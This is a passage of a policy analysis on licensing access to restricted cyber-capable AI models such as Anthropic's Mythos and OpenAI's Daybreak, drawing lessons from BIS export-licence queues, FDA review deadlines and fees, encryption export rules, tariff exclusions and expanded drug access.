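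Small firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but less easily than large ones. An in-house team must show, for instance, a security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. Large companies usually have at least one of these already. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and must have been registered for at least a year, which rules out most people who work alone.

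The rural hospital with four security staff would probably qualify for Defense Access, which would let the team confirm flaws in the hospital's own equipment. To simulate a full break-in, the hospital would need Red Team Access or an outside testing firm with permission to serve clients. Hiring a firm would spare the hospital the paperwork, but the hospital would have to pay for the service. OpenAI has a similar scheme for partners, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists Accenture, a large consultancy, among them. Small organisations may therefore get the benefits of a restricted model mainly by buying services from bigger ones.

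Anthropic and OpenAI offer some help to open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after freely available software. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when it launched Glasswing, and maintainers can now apply for Defense Access as individuals. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure, but does not guarantee it. Prices have also fallen, with Mythos 5.2 costing about a third of what Anthropic planned to charge for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out.

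Foreign organisations are harder to count. Every named Glasswing launch partner is American, and JPMorganChase is the only bank among them. In June, Anthropic announced how many countries were in the new group but didn't name them, so the announcement doesn't show which foreign banks or governments were included. OpenAI says it has given Britain's AI Security Institute an early cyber model, but Daybreak isn't available in every region.

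An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave the clearest account of why a foreign applicant might fail. Anthropic considered the local legal environment, the risk that someone would divert the model's abilities, and the risk that someone could force the organisation to give up access. A well-run bank could fail on the last ground because of its government's powers, which it cannot change. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By December it had removed this list from the page, so applicants now know less about what counts against them.

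Anthropic also works with the US government to review every new applicant for Specialized Access, the highest level. In August, SecurityWeek reported that the company was expanding Glasswing alongside government partners too. A foreign bank that wants to test its payment systems with Specialized Access therefore needs approval from an American company, which consults the American government first.

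### Should defenders go first?

The argument for giving defenders early access is that they can fix flaws before similarly capable models become widely available. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. Its first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Starting with the makers of widely used software is a sensible way to protect many people quickly. If Google fixes a flaw in its browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including small firms outside Glasswing.

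Wider access would not necessarily have led to faster repairs. Anthropic says models now find flaws faster than people can check, report and fix them. A volunteer with 50 unread reports gains little if another hundred companies start scanning his code. This is a reason to limit how many people search the same software, but also to give that volunteer a model that can write the fixes.

The objection that the list favours large firms is strongest where access brings a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and competitors without Mythos had to use weaker tools. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They maintain so much important software that almost any fair process would have included them, but outsiders can't tell how much the business relationship influenced their selection. The advantage also lasts,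 because Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for current models, while newcomers face an in-depth review.

Updates to popular software also don't fix many of the flaws that hurt small organisations. A town's water company, for example, may run a control program that a local contractor wrote 15 years ago and that nobody at Apple or Microsoft will look at. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, but Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

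A head start for large firms is easiest to defend when it is short. Individuals had to wait until October to apply for a Mythos model, six months after the launch partners. Anthropic forecast that rival models could start to appear in December, which left independent defenders with as little as two months to prepare.

Selection could also depend less on the applicant's size. Someone who maintains a small piece of code inside millions of products has no annual report or security certificate, yet a flaw in that code could do more damage than one in a large company's private systems. Anthropic considered this kind of dependence when it expanded Glasswing. An authority issuing access licences could do the same at every level by accepting proof of how many people rely on a system in place of some of the corporate paperwork.

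## Why do licence queues grow, and what shortens them?

There appears to be no public count of pending applications for access to an AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed conditions for their restricted models, but not how many applicants are waiting. The government's licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only 18 days, too short to show how quickly BIS would have handled applications. The evidence on delay therefore comes from older systems, mainly American export licences and approvals of new drugs.

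### How a queue grows

A licensing office can have a long queue even if it can decide more applications than it receives, because applications arrive unevenly and some take far longer to review than others. Reviewers can't work ahead in quiet weeks, so when several hard applications arrive together, a backlog forms, and the office can clear it only in the time left over from new applications.

The simplest mathematical model assumes that applications arrive at random, that review times vary at random (following an exponential distribution), and that the office takes applications one at a time. In the long run, the mean time from filing to decision is

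T = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates measured per week. An office that can decide 20 applications a week and receives 18 takes half a week on average. If it receives 19.8, it takes five weeks. A 10% rise in applications therefore makes the average wait ten times as long.

Real offices don't fit these assumptions exactly, and an office that started with no backlog would take years to reach the five-week average. But waits generally rise steeply as an office nears full capacity. An office needs reviewers with some free time to absorb a busy month, even though that time may look like waste in a budget.

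The formula stops working if applications arrive faster than the office can decide them. Suppose 20 arrive each week and the office decides only 16. After 26 weeks, 104 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits about 6.5 weeks. After a year, 208 are waiting and the wait is 13 weeks. If the office then hires enough people to decide 20 a week, the queue stops growing but doesn't get shorter.

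A temporary closure can also cause delays long after the office reopens. If an office that receives 20 applications a week closes for six weeks, it reopens with a backlog of 120. If it can process 22 a week, the backlog shrinks by only two a week and takes another 60 weeks to clear.

Only a few companies build frontier models, so an authority might review a few dozen applications for release licences a year, and most of the delay would come from testing. Applications for access licences could be far more numerous, since Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 of them applied, an office working at BIS's 2025 pace would take about six and a half years to answer them.

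### The time limits for export licences

BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* gives the bureau 90 calendar days to decide an application or refer it to the President. In the first nine days, BIS checks the paperwork and can approve the application, return it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or send it to other agencies, usually the Defense, Energy and State departments. Those agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation. The remaining 51 days are for settling disagreements between agencies. Congress has also set a non-binding goal of about 30 days for most applications.

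BIS's deadline starts running when it registers the application, but several events pause the count. Time spent getting more information from the applicant, or its agreement to proposed conditions, doesn't count. BIS can also exclude time spent checking a foreign buyer, consulting other governments or waiting for their assurances, and giving Congress a required 30-day notice of certain sensitive exports. If BIS returns an application undecided and the company files it again, the count restarts from zero. An application can therefore be pending for five months without BIS missing its deadline.

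If BIS misses the deadline, the company still can't export its product. However, if a reviewing agency makes no recommendation within 30 days, BIS can proceed as if that agency had no objection. This stops the Defense Department, for example, from blocking an application by ignoring it, but it doesn't help when the application is stuck inside BIS.

### Volumes and waiting times

BIS approves most applications. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* shows that it approved 85% that year, returned 13% without a decision and refused 2%. For most applicants, then, the main burden is the wait. The table combines that report with the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022* and the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which switches to calendar years.

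| Period | Applications processed | Average days | Cases reviewed by the interagency disputes committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 37 | 446 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 | 614 |
| Calendar 2024 | Not given | 60 | Not given |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 | Not given |

By BIS's own figures, nearly all of the increase from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025 had happened by the end of 2024, before President Trump returned to office, although critics of his administration usually compare 2023 with 2025. The 2024 figure deserves some caution, because it comes from a single sentence in which the new leadership defends its own record. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, was still asking for the full 2024 report in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

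Other evidence shows that delays began earlier. In January 2024, a BIS official said that since new chip controls came out three months before, disputes between agencies had overwhelmed the committee that settles them (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says*, 2024). She said the committee was "never designed to handle a large quantity of cases in dispute". A new rule can therefore lengthen a queue both by bringing in more applications and by making each one harder to agree on.

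Processing times vary widely between applications. In testimony reported by the South China Morning Post, the head of BIS at the time said that applications for China took about 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all cases.

The averages also leave out every application that BIS has not decided. Suppose an office decides 90 easy applications in 30 days each and leaves ten hard ones undecided. It can truthfully report an average of 30 days. If it decides those ten the following year, its reported average will rise even though it is clearing its backlog. The figure of 62 days therefore doesn't show how long the undecided applications had been waiting.

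In a stable system, the number of pending applications equals the number decided each day multiplied by the average wait in days. This gives a rough estimate of about 4,000 pending applications for fiscal 2023 and about 5,200 for 2025. The 2025 estimate is probably too low because it leaves out any applications that BIS had put aside.

*Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS processed 53% more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013. Over roughly the same period, the number of posts in its licensing division rose from 217 to 218. The average wait in 2023 was still only 38 days. The strain may instead have slowed BIS's answers to companies asking how the export rules classify a product, which took an average of 141 days in 2022 and 201 days in 2023.

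### The 2025 backlog

Around 5 February 2025, BIS stopped work on many applications. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* cites an industry association's account that BIS had no formal freeze, but its acting head wanted to check whether licences matched the new administration's policy. Licensing officers put some applications on hold in the meantime. BIS employees told companies they didn't know when the pause would end.

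By August, thousands of applications were waiting. One official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to a Reuters story in Maritime Professional, *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). Reuters' anonymous sources blamed the loss of experienced staff and the management of Jeffrey Kessler, who had taken over BIS in March. They said he had urged staff to limit contact with companies, and that employees had trouble getting his office's approval to attend meetings with other agencies. Kessler did not respond to Reuters. The sources also said BIS was still approving some licences, especially for allied countries.

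A favourable policy decision doesn't always produce a licence quickly, as Nvidia found with its H20 chip. BIS had restricted sales of the chip to China earlier in the year. On 14 July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would follow, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that sales would be allowed. At the end of the month BIS still hadn't issued any, although billions of dollars in orders depended on them. Reuters reported on 8 August that the Commerce Department had begun to issue them. Nvidia waited for weeks despite its size and the Secretary's public support, so a small applicant can't expect to hurry the process.

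The delays also affected trade with allies. Chip companies waited an average of 76 days for licences to export to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Then the government shut down for 43 days in the last quarter of the year, which slowed reviews at BIS and the other agencies.

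### The position in 2026

BIS says it processes licences "expeditiously" and that 62 days is well below the 90-day limit. Exporters reported much longer waits in two surveys. The think tank CSIS received substantive answers from 31 technology companies between January and March. In its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. The US-China Business Council surveyed 31 companies in July. Two thirds had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years (Zheng, 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*).

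The surveys and the official average could all be accurate. Many of the surveyed companies make semiconductors or sell to China, while the BIS average includes thousands of simpler exports. Companies with bad experiences were also more likely to answer, as CSIS acknowledges. Zheng's survey treats three months as a breach of the legal limit, but some of those applications may have been within the limit because the clock had stopped. The surveys are good evidence that some applicants wait a very long time, but not of how common such waits are.

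Warren's letter asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many it had processed. Without both numbers, it is hard to tell whether output has fallen 20% since 2023 because the office is slower or because it receives fewer applications. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill from April, would require quarterly figures on applications at each stage and on those pending for 90 days or more. BIS would also have to explain the delay to any applicant still waiting after 120 days. An AI licensing law could include the same duties from the start, since an office can report these totals without revealing anyone's secrets.

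The queue may soon get longer. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to several more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and to data centres anywhere that provide a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Companies may also get less help with their applications than they need. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a department that is focusing more on enforcement and engaging less with industry.

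### More staff

If an office has too few reviewers, the obvious remedy is to hire more. In the overloaded office that decides 16 applications a week, raising capacity to 24 would clear the 26-week backlog in another 26 weeks. But the office would have to make 50% more decisions each week, and new reviewers take time to train. An AI office would also have to compete with developers for people who understand both hacking and frontier models.

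An agency's budget can grow without putting more people on licence decisions. BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that most of its new posts went to an office that protects communications supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

More reviewers also won't help if the delay comes later in the process. Several companies told CSIS that their applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. If a senior official insists on reading every application and can read 16 a week, no more than 16 will be decided each week, whether the reviewers below him finish 20 or 40. CSIS therefore recommends letting career staff decide more of the routine applications. This would probably shorten BIS's queue more than hiring alone, and it would cost much less.

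### Applicant fees

An office that charges fees can collect more income as its workload grows, without waiting for Congress to increase its budget. American export law forbids BIS to charge for a licence application, but the FDA has charged drug companies since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and, in return, accepted targets for how quickly it would act on applications.

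The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 GAO audit. Fees may not explain the whole drop, because the FDA got the money and the targets at the same time and had other reforms under way. But extra reviewers were very likely a large part of the reason, since the agency could hardly have met the targets without them.

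GAO also found drawbacks. The law required the FDA to maintain its own spending on drug reviews, which left a smaller share of its resources for other work. An AI agency with the same arrangement might review new models on time but neglect the logs of those already in use. It might also hesitate to upset the companies that pay its staff, particularly if about five developers paid most of the fees. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the fee in advance and charging it whatever the decision.

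The FDA now charges more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data. A frontier developer could afford a similar fee for a release licence, but a rural hospital seeking an access licence could not. Charging developers for both licences would spare the hospital the fee, though they would probably pass on some of the cost in their prices.

### Sorting by risk and standard conditions

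Moving urgent applications to the front of the queue shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for the rest, because the office's capacity stays the same. In the office that receives 18 applications a week and can decide 20, an application waits an average of 0.45 weeks before anyone starts on it. If half the applications get priority, their average wait falls to 0.08 weeks, but the average for the others rises to 0.82 weeks. This may well be worthwhile if the first group is hospitals and the second is companies that can wait.

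Sorting shortens the whole queue if low-risk applications also get a shorter review. Suppose 12 of the overloaded office's 20 weekly applications are routine, and each of these takes half the usual time to review. The office then has the equivalent of 14 full reviews to do each week and can do 16, so its backlog starts to shrink. Licence exceptions go further by removing some cases from the queue.

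It is hard to tell which applications are routine, because an applicant who knows the criteria can describe a dangerous project so that it qualifies for the short review. Reviewers should therefore give a full review to a random sample of the applications classed as routine, and check later whether the applicants did what they said they would.

Standard conditions save time because reviewers don't have to negotiate every licence from scratch. They also make review times more predictable, which shortens queues even if the average review takes as long as before. In the same office with 18 arrivals, the wait before a review starts would halve if every review took exactly the same amount of time.

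However, the agencies have to agree on the conditions first. In 2014 BIS sent its partner agencies a memorandum on standard licence terms. Defense Department officials told GAO that it was outdated and confusing, and that they weren't sure the agencies had ever agreed to it. They also said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting them. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven, and that the removed conditions either repeated the exporter's own promises or didn't apply to the transaction. GAO concluded that the confusion had sent more cases to the disputes committee. An AI licensing office could avoid this by publishing a short list of conditions that all the agencies have approved, such as named users, 30 days of logs and a ban on resale, and requiring written reasons for any addition.

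### Deadlines and drug safety

A deadline can make officials attend to an application they might otherwise set aside, but it may also make them rush the difficult ones. The FDA's record is a useful test because its fee programme set reviewers specific deadlines. The FDA first aimed to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and later shortened the period to ten months. The goal is six months for drugs that might be a significant improvement. The FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug by sending the company a letter listing the application's problems.

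Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, studied the effects with two colleagues in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008). They found that under the new law, the FDA's approvals of new drugs clustered in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted how many in each group later had safety problems.

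Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Because few drugs are ever withdrawn, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large.

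In a letter to the same journal, FDA staff said that the study had misclassified some of the drugs, and that they found no statistically significant link using the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data, reran the analysis and maintained that the link was still there. Because so few drugs were withdrawn, reclassifying a handful can change the result a lot.

Later studies support a link, though perhaps a weaker one. In a larger 2012 analysis, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a separate team, Downing and colleagues, followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (confidence interval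 about 1.2 to 3.1). Many of these events were new warnings, which are less serious than withdrawals but common enough to give a more reliable estimate.

These studies don't prove that haste caused the problems. A drug with ambiguous trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be still under review as the deadline approaches, and it may also be more dangerous whatever the FDA does. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events, which suggests that the quickest approvals were often the easy ones. But the clustering before deadlines shows that deadlines affected when officials made decisions, and they probably cut at least some reviews short to meet them.

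Fees tied to deadlines probably made drug review much faster but reduced safety by an uncertain amount. Patients also got effective drugs a year earlier, a benefit that counts of withdrawals and warnings don't measure.

A missed problem in a model with published weights would be harder to correct than a missed side effect of a drug, because the FDA can warn doctors and ask the company to withdraw the drug. A deadline for decisions on publishing weights should therefore let officials take more time if they can name a specific test they still need to run. A firm deadline is much less dangerous for decisions on API access.

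### Deemed approval

Deemed approval, which the American AI Security Act would apply to releases, gives the applicant certainty and the office a strong reason to decide on time.

Suppose again that 20 applications arrive each week and the office decides 16, but applicants may go ahead after four weeks if it has not decided by then. The queue grows for 16 weeks, until it reaches 64. It then stops growing only because four of the 20 applications each week go through without a decision. An attacker could exploit this by filing many complicated applications under different names and waiting for the office to run out of time.

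An office about to miss its deadline can also avoid the rule's effect by refusing the application, returning it as incomplete, or asking a question that pauses the deadline. If offices do this often, a rule meant to help applicants will produce more refusals. A law can limit this by allowing only one request for information and requiring specific reasons for a refusal.

Until 2016, a company in the United States had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start if the agency had not acted by then. The agency had to find grounds for an objection in that time, so companies had little reason to volunteer extra safety data. Congress then required the agency to reach a decision on every new chemical before production could begin. Since the change, the agency has usually missed its 90-day deadline, according to a 2023 audit by the Government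 Accountability Office. When the agency is late, it must refund the company's fee, but production still can't start. This puts some pressure on the agency without allowing unreviewed chemicals onto the market, although the audit suggests that a refund alone doesn't keep reviews on time.

Deemed approval is therefore reasonable only where the authority can undo a mistake. A hospital that wants API access to scan its own equipment could start after 20 working days without a decision, with the developer keeping logs and the authority free to close the account. An application to publish the weights of a dangerous model should stay blocked until the authority decides, however long that takes. The law then needs another remedy for delay, such as letting the applicant ask a court to order a decision by a certain date.

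### When the model is used for defence

A delay to an ordinary export licence costs the applicant a sale, which is rarely an emergency. But if a hospital is waiting for a model that could find flaws in its infusion pumps, patients bear much of the risk from a delay, and they have no say in how the hospital or the authority handles the application.

Delay also shortens the defenders' head start, which Anthropic forecast in June would last six to twelve months. The average BIS wait in 2025 was 62 days, and a defender who waited that long for an access licence would lose about a third of a six-month head start. Most companies reported average waits of more than 180 days to CSIS, which would use up nearly all of it.

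A slow licensing office delays both real defenders and the applicants who falsely claim to be defenders. The delay is useful only if reviewers spend it checking applicants' claims. Waiting alone is a poor way to tell the two groups apart, because a patient attacker can apply months in advance, while a hospital often learns that it needs help on the day a manufacturer announces a flaw.

Export licensing has an emergency route that an AI authority could adapt. FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*, a commentary published after the 35-day US government shutdown of 2018–19, explains that the exporter needs a statement of urgency from the customer who will use the product. Medical needs and the threat of a factory shutdown qualify, but the exporter's lost revenue does not. The licence expires 30 days after the end of the month in which BIS grants it. An AI authority could similarly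 give a hospital a few weeks of API access as soon as a manufacturer confirmed a serious flaw, and finish the full review while the hospital's team worked.

Without an open procedure like this, applicants turn to private contacts. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out what was happening to their applications.

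## How do exemptions work, and when do they undermine the rule?

An applicant who qualifies for an exemption doesn't have to wait for a licence. Exemptions also shorten the queue for everyone else if officials publish a rule that covers thousands of similar cases, because those cases leave the queue at once. But if officials decide on each exemption individually, applicants have to wait in a second queue for those decisions.

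### Who decides, and when

| Route | Who decides | When | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence exception | Officials write the rule, and users judge whether they meet it | Before anyone applies | Removes a whole class of cases |
| General licence | The same, often with registration | Before anyone applies | Removes a class of cases, adds short registrations |
| Pre-approved user | An official, once for each organisation | Before its first transaction | Replaces many short reviews with one long one |
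| Individual waiver | An official, for each request | After the applicant asks | Adds a case |
| Emergency access | An official on call | Within hours, with paperwork later | Moves urgent cases forward, leaves the paperwork to do |

Under a licence exception, BIS publishes the conditions and the exporter decides whether its transaction meets them, with no official seeing the transaction beforehand. An exporter that misreads the conditions has broken the law, so much of the work moves from licensing officers to the exporter's lawyers and later to BIS's investigators. Licence exceptions suit transactions that are easy to describe and leave good records.

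General licences work in much the same way. The US Treasury uses them in its sanctions programmes, for instance to give companies until a fixed date to end their contracts with a newly sanctioned firm. Britain's open general export licences also require companies to register, which means telling the government that they will use the licence and accepting inspections of their records. The government then knows who relies on the exemption without having to decide on each company individually.

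An authority can also approve an organisation once for many transactions. BIS has run such a scheme since 2007. It let Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, bring American equipment into their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment. When BIS announced in August 2025 that it was withdrawing this status, it estimated that it would receive about 1,000 more licence applications a year, which pre-approval had made unnecessary.

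An individual waiver saves the authority hardly any work, because somebody still has to read the request, check the facts and write a decision. It helps the applicant mainly when the test is easier than the one for a licence, or when a more senior official decides, although senior officials tend to have the least time.

### Encryption: from individual licences to a standing exception

An exemption eventually replaced most of the US licensing system for encryption exports. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition, and selling it abroad usually required an individual licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA.

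The rules distinguished products mainly by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys and so the work of trying them all. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion values. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, therefore offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

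President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996. Under the rules that followed, a company could export products with 56-bit keys after a one-time review, but only for two years and only if it promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Officials used the exemption to win a concession that Congress had not required.

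The new 56-bit limit allowed 65,536 times as many keys as the old one, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. At the end of that year, Commerce dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed longer keys for banks, insurers and some other users in several dozen countries.

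On 14 January 2000 the US Commerce Department removed the limit on encryption key length for most exports. Under a licence exception called ENC, a company could sell a product to private customers almost anywhere after a single technical review. The exception did not cover seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. In October 2000 the department dropped the waiting period for sales to the European Union and eight other countries.

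The exception shortened the queue because officials reviewed products instead of sales. A company with one product and 500 foreign customers needed one review, when before it might have needed hundreds of licences. The NSA still learned how each product worked, which was a large part of what it wanted from the licensing system. Companies also had to report many of their sales afterwards.

Commerce gave up the old system partly because it no longer kept strong encryption from foreigners. For example, PGP, a free encryption program, spread around the world while the US government investigated its author for exporting munitions (Solicitors Journal, 2026). By then the restrictions were costing American companies sales without much benefit to national security. Online shopping had also given ordinary people a reason to want strong encryption, and several critics had challenged the rules in court.

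The earlier exemption for short keys did lasting damage. Companies had built weak encryption into their products to qualify for it, and many websites and browsers still supported that encryption long after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make some of them use this weak encryption. A capability threshold for AI models could similarly lead developers to weaken their products.

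The article in Solicitors Journal compares these "Crypto Wars" with the order against Anthropic and notes two differences. Developers can control access to models they provide over a network, and most frontier models need a data centre to run. But it also notes that open models tend to catch up within months and often need less powerful hardware. If that continues, a licence for an older model will eventually protect as little as the 56-bit limit did.

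A one-time review also works best when the product carries much the same risk whoever buys it. That may be true of Fable 5, but the danger from Mythos 5 depends more on who uses it. A standing exception for a model like Mythos 5 would have to specify the kind of user and the kind of work it covers, and officials could not rely on a single review of the model.

### Tariffs: a hundred thousand requests

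The United States relied much more on individual exemptions for the tariffs President Trump imposed in March 2018, which were 25% on many steel imports and 10% on many aluminium imports. A company could ask the Commerce Department to exclude a product, mainly on the ground that American producers could not supply enough of it.

Commerce received more than 106,000 requests for exemption from the steel and aluminum tariffs between March 2018 and November 2019, or about 5,300 a month, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020). That is more than the normal licensing caseload of BIS, the bureau in charge of the process, which decided about 38,000 export licence applications in fiscal 2023, or about 3,200 a month.

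Commerce officials checked that a request was complete, invited objections from American producers, reviewed the evidence and then decided. They rejected more than 19,000 requests before reaching a decision because information was incorrect or missing, and GAO found that Commerce had not analysed why so many companies made these mistakes. Officials missed their own time guidelines in about three quarters of cases, and 841 cases took them more than a year. In November 2019, 28,000 requests were still pending. Commerce approved two thirds of the requests it decided.

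Much of this work was unnecessary. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *GAO finds Flaws in 232 Tariff Exclusions* reports that Commerce had approved nearly 207,000 exclusions by September 2021 and that companies had not used most of them. Filing was free, so companies may have requested exclusions for every product they might import. Weak controls at the border also let some importers use exclusions incorrectly, which left $32 million in duties unpaid, but GAO found that importers generally kept to the approved terms.

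Commerce eventually turned some of the repeated exclusions into rules. In December 2020, more than two and a half years after the tariffs began, it published 123 general exclusions for products that American producers had not objected to. Any importer could use them without filing a request. President Trump closed the exclusion process to new requests in February 2025.

### Did political donors get more exemptions?

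A separate agency, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), handled exemptions from the tariffs on Chinese goods. It received 52,747 requests across four rounds. A successful request exempted every importer of the product for a year. The USTR said it would consider whether a tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether companies could buy the product outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

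Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether political connections also mattered. They matched requests to companies listed on American stock markets, which left 7,015 requests with complete data. The USTR had approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. They then collected data on donations from the companies' political action committees, which gather money from employees and pass it to candidates. The donations dated from the 2016 election, before the tariffs existed, so companies could hardly have made them to win exemptions.

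They compared requests using a probit model, a standard method for estimating how several factors change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The model accounted for the type of product, the industry, the tariff round, and the company's size, profits and spending on research and investment. Donations to Republicans, who controlled the executive branch, were associated with a higher chance of approval, and donations to Democrats with a lower one.

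An increase of one standard deviation in Republican donations, about $60,000 for a company with $10 billion in assets, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. That increase would raise an average request's chance from 14.6% to roughly 18.5%. An increase of one standard deviation in Democratic donations, about $17,500 for the same company, lowered the chance by 3.40 points. Lobbying spending raised it by 2.15 points, although this result disappeared in several of the checks.

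The most revealing result is that companies that donated to Democrats were less likely to win approval. Fotak and colleagues see this as evidence of a trade of favours, because the more innocent explanation, that companies with political contacts might explain their case better, would not account for it. Their results for donations held when they left out Republican states or the industries that give most to Republicans.

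Political spending had a modest effect on the total number of approvals. Without it, the USTR would have approved an estimated 928 requests, 94 fewer than it did. This is a net figure because some companies gained and others lost, so politics could have decided more than 94 requests.

Companies do not choose their donations at random, so some unmeasured difference between Republican and Democratic donors could still explain part of the study's result. The sample covers only 13% of the requests and leaves out private companies, which include most small importers. The researchers also say, in a summary published by the Cato Institute, that their findings are specific to one administration.

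One of the paper's other findings looks unreliable. The paper concludes that strategic importance to China was the strongest factor in the USTR's decisions, because the USTR "virtually never" approved products from China's list of priority industries. But this contradicts the paper's own table of averages, where such products make up 62% of the approved requests and only 35% of the rejected ones. The claim that the official criteria mattered most depends on this variable, but the results for donations also appear in a version of the model without it.

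Fotak and colleagues ran a similar test on 14,671 requests in the steel and aluminium process and found no link between political spending and approval. They credit the greater openness of that process, in which Commerce published requests, invited objections and worked under an Inspector General. That is plausible, but officials approved nearly 89% of those requests, so there were few refusals in which to detect favouritism. GAO also cites an alert from the Inspector General that some officials' communications suggested improper influence on reviews in the same process.

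Poor records made favouritism in the China process harder to rule out, because an official who turned down a request for a good reason would have had trouble proving it later. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, quotes an audit which found that the USTR "did not fully document its procedures" and kept inconsistent case files.

### Unapproved drugs: exemptions within hours

Individual exemptions can also work quickly. Under the FDA's expanded access programme, a doctor can treat a patient with a drug that the agency has not approved, outside a clinical trial. Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Expanded Access* (2026), a set of slides partly by FDA staff for an industry-funded webinar, gives four conditions for every request:

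- The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening illness.
- No comparable or satisfactory treatment is available.
- The possible benefit justifies the risk.
- The treatment will not interfere with the development of the drug.

In an emergency, the doctor can telephone the FDA and start treatment as soon as an official agrees. The doctor then has 15 working days to send the paperwork, and must tell the hospital's ethics board within five working days of starting treatment. In other cases, the ethics board must agree beforehand and the doctor must send the FDA a written request. Treatment can normally begin after 30 days if the agency has not objected, which is a form of deemed approval.

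The FDA allowed 5,697 of the 5,753 requests for investigational drugs it reviewed between fiscal 2012 and 2015, or 99%, according to GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017). It answered half of the emergency requests in less than a day. The median response time for other single-patient requests was three days at the agency's drug centre and 19 days at its smaller centre for biological treatments. Most refusals involved incomplete applications, unsafe doses, drugs that had already failed to treat the illness, or patients who had other options.

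The FDA approves 99% of the requests it receives, but it receives only those for which the manufacturer has already agreed to supply the drug. The high rate therefore doesn't show that the review is pointless. GAO found that little was known about how many requests manufacturers turn down. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, the FDA believes refusals usually come from the companies, often because of limited supply or safety concerns. A patient's chance of getting a drug is therefore lower than 99%, by an unknown amount.

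Exempting a hospital from a licence requirement for AI models would leave the same gap, because the developer could still refuse to serve the hospital. Some drug manufacturers told GAO that they hesitated to provide their drugs because a bad reaction in one of these patients might lead the FDA to halt their trials. A developer might similarly worry that an exempted customer's mistake would lead to another order like the one in June.

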